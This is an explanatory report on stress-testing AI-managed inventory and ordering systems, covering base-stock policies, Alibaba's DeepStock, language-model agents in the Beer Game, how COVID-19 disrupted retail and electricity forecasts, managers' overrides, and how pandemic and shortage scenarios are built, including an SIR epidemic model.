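# Stress-Testing AI-Managed Supply Systems Against Pandemics and Shortages

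## AI systems that manage supplies, and what a stress test of them is

Inventory control means deciding how much of a product to order, and when, before knowing how much people will want. Computers have done part of this work for decades. At least one very large retailer now leaves nearly all of it to AI, and researchers have begun to give the same job to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A stress test runs such a system through a severe but plausible event, such as an epidemic or a factory fire, to find out whether and where it fails and how it recovers. Testers nearly always simulate the event because causing a real one would be harmful or impractical.

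"Controller" means whatever makes the ordering decision, whether that is a fixed formula, an optimisation program, a trained neural network or a language model.

### What a controller decides

Time is divided into periods, usually days or weeks. At the start of each period, the controller receives the stock on hand, the supply line (goods ordered but not yet delivered), the backlog (goods still owed to customers) and a forecast of demand. It returns one number, the size of the order. The order arrives after a delay called the lead time. Most of the difficulty comes from this delay, because today's order has to meet next week's demand, which is not yet known.

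Demand that the stock cannot meet may wait, in which case it joins the backlog, or it may disappear, in which case the seller has lost the sale. The difference is small on paper. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, a paper on the ordering system of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, write out both versions. If *I* is the stock on hand, *d* the day's demand and *A* the delivery due next morning, tomorrow's stock is

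max(*I* − *d*, 0) + *A* with lost sales, and *I* − *d* + *A* with a backlog.

In the backlog version, the stock level can go below zero, and the negative number is the amount owed to customers. In the lost-sales version, unmet demand goes unrecorded. If a shelf empties at noon, the sales data don't show how many customers wanted the product that afternoon. Alibaba therefore has to estimate demand on such days by extrapolating from the time at which the stock ran out. Shortages thus make demand data less reliable just when a controller most needs them. They also complicate the most common measure of service, the fill rate, which is the share of demand met from stock, because calculating it requires an estimate of demand.

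The standard textbook controller is the order-up-to policy, also called base-stock. It keeps a fixed target and orders whatever is missing:

order = max(target − (stock on hand + supply line − backlog), 0).

Suppose a hospital store hands out 10 boxes of gloves a day, orders every morning and waits three days for delivery. Once today's order is placed, the boxes on the shelf and on the way must last four days, until tomorrow's order arrives. The target is therefore 40 boxes plus 12 for safety, or 52. With 15 boxes on the shelf, 20 on the way and none owed to the wards, the store orders 52 − 35 = 17. If the shelf is empty and the wards are owed 8 boxes, with the same 20 on the way, it orders 52 − 12 = 40. A controller that ignored the boxes on the way would order 37 in the first case instead of 17, and would repeat the mistake every morning until the deliveries began to pile up.

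### Three kinds of controller

The oldest arrangement feeds a forecast into a fixed rule. One program estimates demand from recent sales, and another turns the estimate into an order, using a formula like the one above or a more elaborate search. Xie and colleagues call this "predict-then-optimise", and a significant part of Alibaba's product range ran on it until recently. It is easy to maintain and fairly easy to diagnose, because a bad order comes from either a bad forecast or a bad rule, and an engineer can inspect the two separately.

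A learned policy is a neural network that goes from the current state to an order in one step. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning: the program tries out orders in a simulation, often one that replays past sales, and shifts towards those that cost less. Alibaba's DeepStock is a learned policy with some of the textbook put back in. The network does not output the order itself. It outputs a target, and the order is

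max(network's target − total inventory, 0),

where total inventory includes the supply line. The target, moreover, is a weighted sum of five quantities (short-term and long-term past demand, short-term and long-term forecast demand, and a constant), and the network supplies only the weights, which it computes from the inventory and about 190 facts about the product and its situation. These two constraints matter a good deal in practice. In one of Alibaba's internal tests, the same training method without them left products out of stock on a further 10% of days and held goods about six days longer. But they are a steer and not a guarantee. As Xie and colleagues point out, the network could in principle learn to undo both, and a badly chosen target in an unfamiliar situation still produces a bad order.

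Since October 2025, DeepStock has managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its consumer shopping platform. It covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse, each of which needs its own regular decision. Alibaba had used reinforcement learning on part of its range since 2020, at first with separate models for different groups of products. The new version uses a single network for all of them.

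The reported gains are mostly in lower stock. When Alibaba extended the system to all imported and 87% of domestic products in April 2025, stock turned over one day faster for imports and two days faster for domestic goods than in a simulation of the old system, and products ran out no more often. The company estimates that this would reduce an assumed stock of 5 billion yuan by 350 million. In a later comparison, imported goods spent 20% less time in the warehouse in July and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Xie and colleagues chose those months because they are calm, without big promotions, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves open how a system that runs on less stock behaves during a disruption or a surge in demand. Alibaba aims to retrain the network every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data, which will seldom include anything like a pandemic.

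A language-model agent works from text. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) describes a simulation, built from a classroom factory game, in which a separate language model runs each company in a supply chain. Every period, the model receives the rules, its own stock and cash, its last six periods of history, any announced disruption and the other companies' public messages. It replies with a whole number of units to order, a public message and a short statement of reasons. Such an agent doesn't have to be trained on inventory data, and it can take in an announcement such as "fire at the supplier's plant", which a formula has no input for. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same state can produce different orders on different runs. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this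 problem.

Evidence on language-model agents in real supply chains is thinner than Alibaba's evidence on DeepStock, but expectations are high. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on supply-chain software with AI agents will grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells business software, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. More interestingly, given that connection, they warn that companies whose agents use similar data and logic could all turn to the same suppliers at once and deepen the shortage each is trying to avoid.

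### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

Companies can deepen a shortage without any AI. Generations of business students have seen this in the Beer Game, a board game that grew out of Jay Forrester's work on industrial dynamics. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes the standard rules. Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, each player receives an order, ships what is in stock, and orders more from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews its own beer. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case on backorder costs $1.00. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. The players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Everyone begins with 12 cases in stock and a steady demand of four cases a week. The only shock comes in week 5, when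 customer demand rises permanently to eight cases a week.

In the eleven games that Sterman analysed, with 44 players who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives, stocks ran down along the chain, backlogs grew, and players' panic orders then arrived and created a glut. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Teams' costs were about ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, and most players blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves. Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders and estimated that, on average, players took account of only 34% of their supply line. He compares them to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one comes.

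The growth of order swings from the retailer up to the factory is the bullwhip effect. The usual measure, which Amar applies to each company in turn, is

bullwhip ratio = variance of the company's orders ÷ variance of customer demand.

A ratio of 1 means that a company's orders vary exactly as much as its end customers' purchases, and a ratio above 1 means amplification. Sterman reports a factory variance 5.5 times that of retail orders, but that figure should not be compared with this ratio because its denominator is the variance of retail orders, not of end customers' purchases.

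Forgetful players are only part of the explanation. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, a 2026 paper on language models in the Beer Game, lists four operational causes that earlier research had identified: demand forecasting, ordering in batches, rationing and price changes. The glove store shows how forecasting can amplify a change in demand. Suppose that stock and supply line together stood at the target of 52 after yesterday's order, and that the wards then take 14 boxes instead of 10, leaving a total of 38. If the forecast also rises to 14, the target becomes 4 × 14 + 12 = 68, and the store orders 30 boxes instead of the usual 10. The wards took four extra boxes, but the supplier receives an order for twenty extra, even though the arithmetic is correct. If the forecast moves only a fifth of the way towards 14, the order is about 17.

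Yet the bullwhip persisted when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed the operational causes in a controlled experiment and told all players the distribution of demand. A test of an AI controller should therefore look for both amplification that follows from the structure of the chain and amplification that the controller adds through its own misjudgement. Amar provides a yardstick for the first kind. Companies that passed on the orders they received had ratios of 1 or a little less, while companies that followed an order-up-to policy with a smoothed forecast had a ratio of about 6 at the retailer and 41 at the far end of the chain. Customers received everything they asked for in both cases, so the fill rate alone would not have shown the amplification.

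### What counts as a stress test

Amar then tested the same scripted policies against a disaster. In period 5 of 12, a fire destroys the last supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods. Under the order-up-to policy, the ratio at that supplier rose from 41 to about 120, and after the fire the policy called for orders larger than a truck could carry to reach its target. Customers still received all their goods. The figures are rough because they come from three sets of random demand and vary widely between them. The exercise still has all the parts of a stress test: a controller, a shock (a sudden large change in demand, supply, delivery time or staffing), and a scenario, which specifies the shock period by period so that a simulator can run it.

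Three other activities are easily confused with a stress test. One is an average-case benchmark, which measures how well a controller performs over a large sample of ordinary conditions. Alibaba's offline evaluation, for example, averages results over 5,000 randomly chosen products from February to April 2025. An average can completely hide a rare disaster. Long and colleagues argue that a controller with low average costs but occasional wild orders is of no practical use, because one wild order travels up the supply chain and distorts everyone else's orders. A benchmark that reports only a mean cannot show the reliability gap, which is the difference between performance in ordinary conditions and performance under a shock or in the worst runs.

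Sensitivity analysis changes an input slightly, say the lead time from three days to four, and records how far the result moves. It is informative near normal conditions, but an epidemic can change demand, lead times and staffing together, and systems with delays and capacity limits do not respond in proportion to the size of a change. Forecasting estimates how likely an event such as a fire is. A stress test assumes the event happens and examines what would follow, so it can be run even when nobody can estimate the event's probability. Failing a stress test therefore does not show that a controller is likely to fail in use, since that depends on how likely the scenario is.

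The term "stress test" is borrowed from other fields. Ivanov (2025), in *Literature review on the stress tests developed and applied in non-food supply chains*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares definitions from several disciplines. Cardiologists make patients exercise to detect coronary disease, and engineers artificially age fuel-cell materials. In finance, a stress test assesses whether a bank or a whole financial system could withstand a crisis. This use made the term common. After the crisis of 2008–09, banks had to demonstrate that they could survive a run on their money, as NC State's *Stress testing isn't just for banks anymore* recounts. Ivanov credits a 2020 article by David and Edith Simchi-Levi with extending the idea to supply chains. The article, written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, called for a stress test of critical supply chains.

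Ivanov defines a stress test as a simulation, by computer or by people, that determines whether a supply chain can withstand disruptions and recover from them. Under this definition, the test is of the chain, including its factories, routes and suppliers. This report is concerned with testing the AI controller that makes the decisions, because a sound chain can still suffer if its controller orders badly. One of the computing definitions in Ivanov's report comes closer to this, describing a stress test as running a system in conditions its designers did not expect. Of the 61 studies Ivanov reviews, 32 include supplier failures, 8 include demand shocks and 6 include workforce shocks, although a pandemic brings all three. AI appears mostly as a tool for testers, who use it to predict disruptions or find hidden suppliers.

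Alibaba trains the DeepStock network in a simulation where every delivery takes a fixed number of days. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy might fail to keep enough stock if real lead times became highly random, but say that it has worked well in practice, where lead times do vary, and that a simpler simulation makes for better training. That is a fair answer for the variation Alibaba has met so far, but it doesn't show how the network would perform if a port closed for six weeks, which a simulator could examine.

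### Legal duties to test

The EU's AI Act does not at present oblige anyone to stress-test a stock-ordering system. Its robustness clause, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It mentions backup plans but not stress tests. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the clause from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Even then, the clause will probably not cover most ordering systems, such as software that orders a hospital's gloves. The infrastructure category covers safety components in digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples leave out even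 a system that forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid. However, the European Commission treats an AI system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to judge who is eligible for a preventive health screening, so the Act may well cover software that rations scarce treatment on an authority's behalf.

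## What the COVID-19 pandemic did to automated forecasts and ordering

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unplanned stress test of automated forecasting and ordering systems. Within a few weeks in early 2020, sales of some groceries doubled, restaurants closed, and warehouse staff fell ill or had to isolate. The systems involved were mostly statistical forecasts and fixed ordering rules, and their owners have had more than six years to change them. The causes of the trouble have changed less, because they lie in how demand behaves and how companies record it. Some of the most useful records come from grocers, delivery companies and power grids, though hospital prediction tools also ran into difficulty.

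### Instacart and DoorDash

Instacart delivers groceries from other companies' shops in North America. Customers order online, and people the company calls shoppers collect the goods. Instacart does not control the shops' stock, so a machine-learning model estimates the probability that each item will be on the shelf when the shopper arrives. If the probability is low, the app suggests choosing a replacement. The model is trained on shoppers' records of whether they found each item.

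*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that Instacart's estimates went wrong from mid-March 2020, when its measure of item availability fell from 93% to 61%. The model's training data came from a time when people bought toilet paper occasionally, but now they were clearing the shops of it. Engineers cut the training data from several weeks to ten days at most, refreshed the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned the model's settings. By early June the measure had recovered to about 85%.

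The model may not be entirely to blame. Vanian loosely describes the measure as how many items shoppers find, and shoppers find fewer items in emptier stores however good the predictions are. Instacart's later account, *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, adds that the company took on hundreds of thousands of new shoppers during this time, some of whom may have been worse at finding items.

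DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, had a similar problem and found nearly the opposite remedy. Its model predicts demand in each region for each half-hour so that the company can call up enough drivers. In past years people had eaten out more from March to May, and the model predicted the same again. Instead, restaurants closed their dining rooms, people ordered in, and the model severely underpredicted demand. Cai (2020) reports in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* that the engineers tried using less data from before the pandemic and, separately, less from its chaotic first weeks. Neither helped, and sometimes the predictions got worse. The predictions improved when the engineers extended the training data further back, from eight weeks to a full year.

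This, together with new settings and better-chosen inputs, raised the share of the time that predictions stayed within the company's target range from 67% to 95% in a three-week test. The new model had already trained on pandemic data before the test, so the test does not show how accurate it would have been in March.

The two remedies probably differ because the models work differently. DoorDash's model takes recent demand as an input, such as the orders from three days ago, so it can adjust to a change without discarding older data. A longer history gives it more examples of how one week's demand relates to the next. For Instacart, records from a month when shelves were full were little help in predicting whether a shop had toilet paper on a given afternoon during the shortage.

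### Electricity forecasts in lockdown

Electricity data measure demand more cleanly than shop sales do, because meters record what people consume, whereas sales don't show what a shop could have sold when its shelf was empty. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested a model of the type used by EDF, the main French electricity provider. It adds up separate effects for the time of year, the day of the week, the temperature and recent consumption. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019, then measured its average error as a percentage of actual consumption. They did the same for several alternatives.

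| Forecasting method | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Self-correcting model | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Self-correcting model, given the lockdown date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Ordinary model, treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

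The self-correcting model multiplies each effect by a factor and revises the factors as new data arrive. In simplified form,

new factor = old factor + gain × (actual consumption − forecast).

A small gain keeps the forecast steady in calm periods, and a large gain lets it react. In the third row of the table, the researchers marked the start of lockdown as a break, which made the gain large then. Nearly half of the improvement over the ordinary model came from this single date, which a person had to supply.

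The Saturday rule was a crude method that treated French weekdays in lockdown as Saturdays, because factories and offices were shut. On its own it did badly because it predicted too little consumption. The other methods predicted too much, so adding the rule to the combination cut the error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. In the following weeks it made the combination very slightly worse.

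Obst and colleagues also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. Applying the Italian change to the French model cut its typical error on the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian consumption then recovered faster than French consumption, and by the second period the correction was making the French forecasts worse. All these figures make the models look somewhat better than they would in real use, because the researchers fed them actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

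The effect on forecasts differed across other grids. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a 2020 paper, compares April 2020 with April 2019. California's grid operator overestimated demand by 1.28% in April 2019 and by 5.39% in April 2020. Germany went from a 3.51% underestimate to a 2.49% overestimate, a smaller error. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) finds that errors in most American markets shrank after May, and calls the overall effect on forecasting limited.

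### Why forecasts and orders went wrong

The French error is a fairly pure case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. The model was trained on data from normal working Mondays, and the pandemic suddenly put an end to those. Retraining corrects the problem only once enough new data exist, and by then conditions may have changed again.

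A second, familiar problem for shops was that sales records miss demand when shelves are empty. Statisticians call such data censored, and retraining on sales records alone will not reveal what customers wanted. Mitchell, Maull and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of COVID-19 on the UK fresh food supply chain*, studied £4.8 billion of British food purchases from early 2020 and warn that these do not measure demand, because of shortages and rationing. One remedy is to record when each product ran out, as *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset for fresh-food retail, does. A forecaster can then estimate the missing sales from the hours when the product was in stock.

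Censoring does more damage when the forecast feeds back into the order. Suppose a bakery's customers alternate between wanting 60 loaves one day and 100 the next. It bakes 80, the average, and throws away what it does not sell. It sells 60 and 80, so its average sales are 70. If it now bakes 70, it sells 60 and 70, and the average falls to 65. If it keeps adjusting this way, it ends up baking 60 loaves and turning people away every other day, with sales figures that seem to justify it. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) examines this "spiral-down" effect in a simulated inventory, where a forecasting method that allowed for the missing demand reduced lost sales and needed less stock.

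Rationing pushes the error in the other direction. If a supplier can fill only half of every order, a shop that needs 300 packs has a reason to ask for 600. When every shop does this, the supplier receives orders for twice the real demand and may expand production to meet them. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* found such behaviour in the records of a Chinese grocery chain with 73 stores, covering 3,251 products and 1,370 days. When the central warehouse ran low, stores rushed to build up their own stocks, which raised the study's measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. The evidence from the pandemic is less precise. Seifert and Isaksson, in *The bullwhip effect in supply chains and how to prevent it*, report that managers double-ordered and overstocked when demand rebounded after the shutdowns, but they do not say by how much.

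### How much history a forecast should use

Instacart's cut from several weeks to ten days involves a trade-off that simple arithmetic makes clear. Suppose that demand for a product is 100 packs a day, rises to 300 for 14 days, and then falls to 80 because people have full cupboards. The shop forecasts with the average of the last 28 days. When the surge ends, the forecast is

(14 × 100 + 14 × 300) ÷ 28 = 200.

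That is far too low for the surge that has just ended and far too high for the demand that follows. Two weeks later, customers are buying 80 a day but the average is still 190, because the 14 surge days remain in it and 14 days at 80 have replaced the 14 days at 100.

A 10-day average reaches 300 on the tenth day of the surge and falls to 80 ten days after the surge ends. For the first four days after the surge, it is less accurate than the 28-day average because it rose all the way to 300. After that, it is much more accurate.

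The price comes in calm periods, when a shorter average moves about more in response to chance. An order-up-to policy then magnifies the movement. Each morning it replaces yesterday's sales and adjusts its target for any change in the forecast. If the target covers *n* days of demand and the average runs over *p* days, then

order = yesterday's demand + (*n* ÷ *p*) × (yesterday's demand − the demand that drops out of the average).

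When demand varies randomly and independently from day to day, it follows that

bullwhip ratio = (1 + *n* ÷ *p*)² + (*n* ÷ *p*)².

With a target that covers four days, the ratio is 1.33 for the 28-day average and 2.12 for the 10-day average. The faster 10-day forecast makes orders considerably more erratic even when there is no disruption. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) analyse this connection between forecasting, lead times and order swings more generally in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*.

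During the surge, the shop with the 10-day average orders 380 packs a day for ten days, then 300 a day for four days. It then orders nothing for eleven days, because it already has enough on the shelf and on the way. (This assumes that customers wait for packs that are out of stock.) The shop with the 28-day average has smoother orders but runs short in the surge. Two weeks after the surge, it still has 760 packs on the shelf or on the way, enough for nine and a half days instead of four. Vegetables keep for four to ten days in a shop, so this much stock leads to waste. A fixed average has to trade off performance during the surge against performance afterwards, but a policy trained on varied demand might handle both phases better.

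British suppliers saw something very like the sudden stop. Mitchell and colleagues interviewed an importer of fresh produce that received orders at 120% for the first 18 days of the epidemic, before they "dropped to zero". The supermarket's buyers had left the ordering algorithm to run unattended, and it had ordered more than customers wanted. Other suppliers told similar stories. Mitchell and colleagues do not give the supermarkets' formulas, so the cause may have been more complicated than a moving average, but an ordinary order-up-to rule can produce the same pattern.

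The algorithms had to forecast sales that changed sharply from week to week. Sales of broccoli rose by 34% in the week to 22 March and fell by 21% in the next, although the total over twelve weeks was the same as in 2019.

### What restored service

Retraining clearly improved the forecasts at DoorDash and probably did at Instacart. Simpler rules also helped. Instacart later wrote that its models respond slowly to abrupt changes because they need many observations first, so it added adjustable thresholds. Customers can order a product with a predicted 70% chance of being on the shelf when the threshold is 60%, but the product disappears from the app if staff raise the threshold to 75%. A higher threshold gives customers a smaller selection, but they receive more of what they order. Staff can change the threshold for one retailer, place or type of product without retraining the model. Instacart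 does not say how much the thresholds contributed.

The pandemic's effect on automated forecasts and ordering is hard to isolate because so much changed at the same time. Nobody can observe the same spring without the pandemic, and comparing March with February, or with the previous March, also picks up the effects of new customers, new staff and government restrictions. Some forecasts would have recovered as the panic buying ended, whatever the engineers did. Sales of tinned tomatoes in Britain had already begun to fall back towards their 2019 level in the week before the government announced the lockdown, and Cai notes that DoorDash's old model partly recovered without retraining.

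The DoorDash and French studies are stronger in one respect, because they compare old and new models on the same days. The comparison shows which forecast was better in the pandemic, but not how many late meals or wasted vegetables a better forecast would have prevented.

We also can't tell from these cases how common failure was, because companies and journalists write about systems that broke or that someone is proud of having fixed, and less about systems that coped without trouble. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) mentions research that credits AI-based planning with raising the in-stock rate for essential products at the Chinese retailer JD.com by 50% in February 2020. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that Britain's fresh-food supply was highly resilient despite the trouble with orders.

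### Whether human overrides helped

People stepped in almost everywhere. EDF's experts had to correct the electricity forecasts in the first weeks of lockdown, and British supermarket buyers began changing orders by hand. At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, stylists use AI recommendations to choose what to send each customer. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes themselves when the recommendations fell behind. None of these accounts includes a measurement of whether the interventions helped. They made things harder at first for the British importer, which stopped trusting its customer's orders, made its own production plan, and ended up with twice its normal waste bill.

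The best evidence suggests that managers' changes to automated orders reduced product availability during the pandemic. Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, studied a distribution centre of a large European online grocer. Its system recommended orders with an order-up-to policy, and managers could override it by changing the safety stock, the extra amount held against forecasting errors. The researchers used daily records for 28 products in 2020 to simulate what would have happened if the managers had left the safety stock alone. The share of days on which a product stayed in stock would have been 10.6% higher, or about nine percentage points. In the year before the pandemic, on a smaller set of products, availability did not clearly differ between the managers' orders and the algorithms'.

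The managers' orders led to more stock on average than the system's own rule would have, yet products ran out more often, which suggests that the extra stock was in the wrong products or came at the wrong time. The system could have done better too. Its rule, as the researchers reconstructed it, set the safety stock from the last 30 days of forecasting errors, so it was slow to adjust when the errors grew. Simple exponential smoothing, which gives recent errors more weight, would have raised availability by 16.2% over the managers' orders, and a much more elaborate statistical model did no better.

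These figures probably overstate how well the algorithms performed. Wang and colleagues had to use recorded sales as demand, a problem they acknowledge. When a shelf ran empty, recorded sales could not exceed the stock available, so the simulated rule had less demand to meet than there really was. The simulation also assumes that suppliers would have delivered the same fraction of the rule's orders as they did of the actual ones. The study covers one company and only one kind of override. I would not conclude from it that managers should never intervene, but it weakens the assumption that a person will do better than a formula simply because conditions are unusual.

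Censored sales can also mislead managers. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a study of perishable goods at a European supermarket chain, found that staff reduced the system's proposed order about 21% of the time after a recent stockout, against 15% otherwise. They apparently mistook low sales for low demand, and their cuts made another stockout more likely. Simulations suggested that blocking these cuts would prevent many of the repeat stockouts at little extra cost.

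Overrides have helped elsewhere. In a large field experiment at a chain selling spare parts, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* found that letting merchants adjust the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average. The experiment did not test a pandemic, but it does show that people sometimes have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Companies still have to decide which overrides to allow, and for how long.

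An override also needs an end date. In the example above, a planner who enters a forecast of 300 on the second day of the surge helps the shop a good deal. But if the override is still in place after the surge, the shop is buying for 300 customers when it has 80. *The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021) recommends weekly rules for removing overrides, for instance once the system's own forecast has caught up, and regular comparisons of the overrides' errors with the system's.

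## Building pandemic and shortage scenarios

The spring of 2020 tested forecasting and ordering systems against one sequence of events, and the next epidemic will follow a different one. To test a controller in advance, somebody has to describe a hypothetical emergency in enough detail for a simulator to run it. "A severe flu season" is too vague, because the scenario must specify how many boxes of gloves the wards request on day 40, how long a delivery ordered on day 36 will take, and whether the controller has received a warning that the supplier is in trouble.

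### What a scenario specifies

Demand can change in both level and mix. An infection that spreads by touch calls for different protective equipment from one that spreads through the air, so a hospital may need far more of one product and no more of another. On the supply side, factories can lose capacity, deliveries can slow and staff can fall ill. Testers also have to decide what information the controller has. Two fires that destroy the same goods are different scenarios if the supplier announces one the same afternoon and the buyer discovers the other when a delivery fails to arrive.

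For each of these quantities, the scenario gives the size of the change, its starting date, its length and the way back to normal. It must also state which quantities change together, and the hospital glove store from the first section shows why. The store hands out 10 boxes a day, waits three days for delivery and orders up to a target of 52. Just before each delivery, it has

52 − (lead time + 1) × daily demand

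boxes left, which is normally 12. If demand rises to 12 boxes a day, 4 are left. If the lead time rises to four days instead, 2 are left. If both happen, the result is 52 − 5 × 12 = −8, and the store owes the wards 8 boxes. A tester who tried the two changes separately would have passed the store both times.

Changes often coincide because of a connection the buyer does not know about. *Use AI to Stress Test Your Supply Chain* (Handfield and DeGrange, 2025) describes an American maker of automation and aerospace systems that moved many of its direct suppliers to Mexico after the tariffs of 2018. The company later found that many of these suppliers' components still came from China. A scenario that closed Chinese factories but left the Mexican ones running at full capacity would have been wrong for this company.

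### Pandemics, closures and long shortages

The same six or so quantities produce very different emergencies.

| | Pandemic | Fire at one factory | Memory-chip shortage of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Surges for some products and collapses for others | Steady at first, then inflated by precautionary orders | High, because of AI data centres |
| Supply | Many sites lose staff at overlapping times | One site stops and the rest keep working | Factories work, but cannot keep up with demand |
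| Duration | Months or years, often in waves | Weeks or months, until repair | Possibly years, until new factories open or demand falls |
| Weak point of the usual remedy | The backup supplier has the same problem | The backup supplier may lack spare capacity | Nothing is broken, so there is no repair to wait for |

Much of the literature deals with the middle column. Ivanov's review groups pandemic studies separately, as those involving a long crisis and shocks such as lockdowns, panic buying and fluctuating workforces.

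The memory-chip shortage differs from both because it began with demand. Phone and computer makers have to compete for chips with AI data centres, which need large amounts of memory. A phone maker's ordering system therefore faces a supply shortage even though no factory has failed. A scenario needs a limit on what the supplier will deliver, a rising price and a rule for dividing the chips among customers. It should also run for well over a year, because new chip factories take years to build. A controller that gets through a six-week gap by using up its safety stock may be unable to manage a shortage this long.

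### Replaying past data

The most direct way to build a scenario is to take one from the records. A tester picks a period, say February to June 2020, and collects the daily demand, deliveries, lead times and staff absences. For days when a product ran out, the tester estimates the demand that went unrecorded. The simulator then goes through the days in order, giving the controller only the information its owner had at the time, including the forecasts. Each day, the controller places an order and the simulator calculates the resulting stock. The tester compares this with the stock that the actual orders produced.

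Replay's great advantage is that it uses combinations of events that really happened, such as a change in broccoli sales while the warehouse was short of staff. But the record contains only the responses to orders that companies actually placed. If the new controller orders twice as much, the tester must assume how much the supplier would have sent, and that assumption can determine the result. The simulated supplier will also not react as a real one might, by rationing its customers or hiring a second shift.

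The historical record is also short. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues point out in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* that past epidemics are a small subset of the possible ones, and they compare the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 2009, which differed enormously in deaths. A controller tuned on replays of 2020 may only learn to handle a repeat of that year. If its training data include the spring of 2020, the replay does not test whether it can handle surprise.

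Testers can get some variety by modifying historical data, for example by making a surge 50% larger or moving it to December. They can also use only one part of the data, as the typhoon study of language models in the Beer Game does by calibrating a port closure to past storms.

### Combining steps, trends and seasons

When suitable records don't exist, testers can draw the demand curve themselves from simple parts:

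demand = base × season × trend × shock + random variation.

Suppose the glove store's base demand is 10 boxes a day, winter raises it by a fifth, and ten weeks of growth at 1% a week have added about a tenth. If an outbreak then multiplies demand by 2.5, the store needs about 33 boxes a day. Lead time and supplier capacity each follow their own curve. The tester can give two controllers exactly the same days by reusing the seed, the number that fixes the random variation.

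This method helps testers find the causes of failures. If a controller copes with a sudden jump in demand but fails when demand climbs slowly, the tester knows to examine how it responds to gradual change. The method also makes it easy to produce many scenarios. Five features at three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and running each with 100 random seeds takes 24,300 runs. Testers usually run fewer scenarios, such as the grid of 22 inventory scenarios in one test of learned policies, or use a program to search for the most damaging combinations.

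However, how realistic the curves are depends on the judgment of the person who draws them. A grid treats every combination alike, so it may pair a tenfold rise in demand with a fully staffed warehouse and normal lead times. Fixed curves also leave out feedback. In the Chinese grocery chain described in the previous section, stores ordered more because the central warehouse was running low. A demand curve drawn in advance cannot respond to the controller's own shortages, so the test may miss the part of a crisis that the controller creates.

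### Epidemic models

An epidemic model derives several of the curves from one cause. The standard version divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and takes the name SIR from their initials. If *S*, *I* and *R* are their shares of the population, then

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*.

Susceptible people catch the infection from infected people they meet, at a rate set by β. Infected people recover at the rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The ratio *R*₀ = β/γ is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible.

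For a warehouse, the useful quantity is the largest share of people infected at the same time. The peak comes when new infections balance recoveries. By the second equation, this happens when β*S* = γ, or *S* = 1/*R*₀. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

d*I*/d*S* = −1 + 1/(*R*₀*S*).

At the start, nearly everybody is susceptible and almost nobody is infected. Integrating from there gives

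*I* = 1 − *S* + (ln *S*)/*R*₀,

and putting in *S* = 1/*R*₀ gives the peak:

peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln *R*₀)/*R*₀.

For *R*₀ = 2.5, this is 1 − 1.916/2.5, or about 23%. It is only 6% for *R*₀ = 1.5 but 40% for *R*₀ = 4, so a modest error in *R*₀ greatly changes the staffing problem. Longer infections stretch the curve without changing the height of its peak. If *R*₀ is 2.5 and infections last ten days, more than a tenth of the population is infected at once for a little over five weeks.

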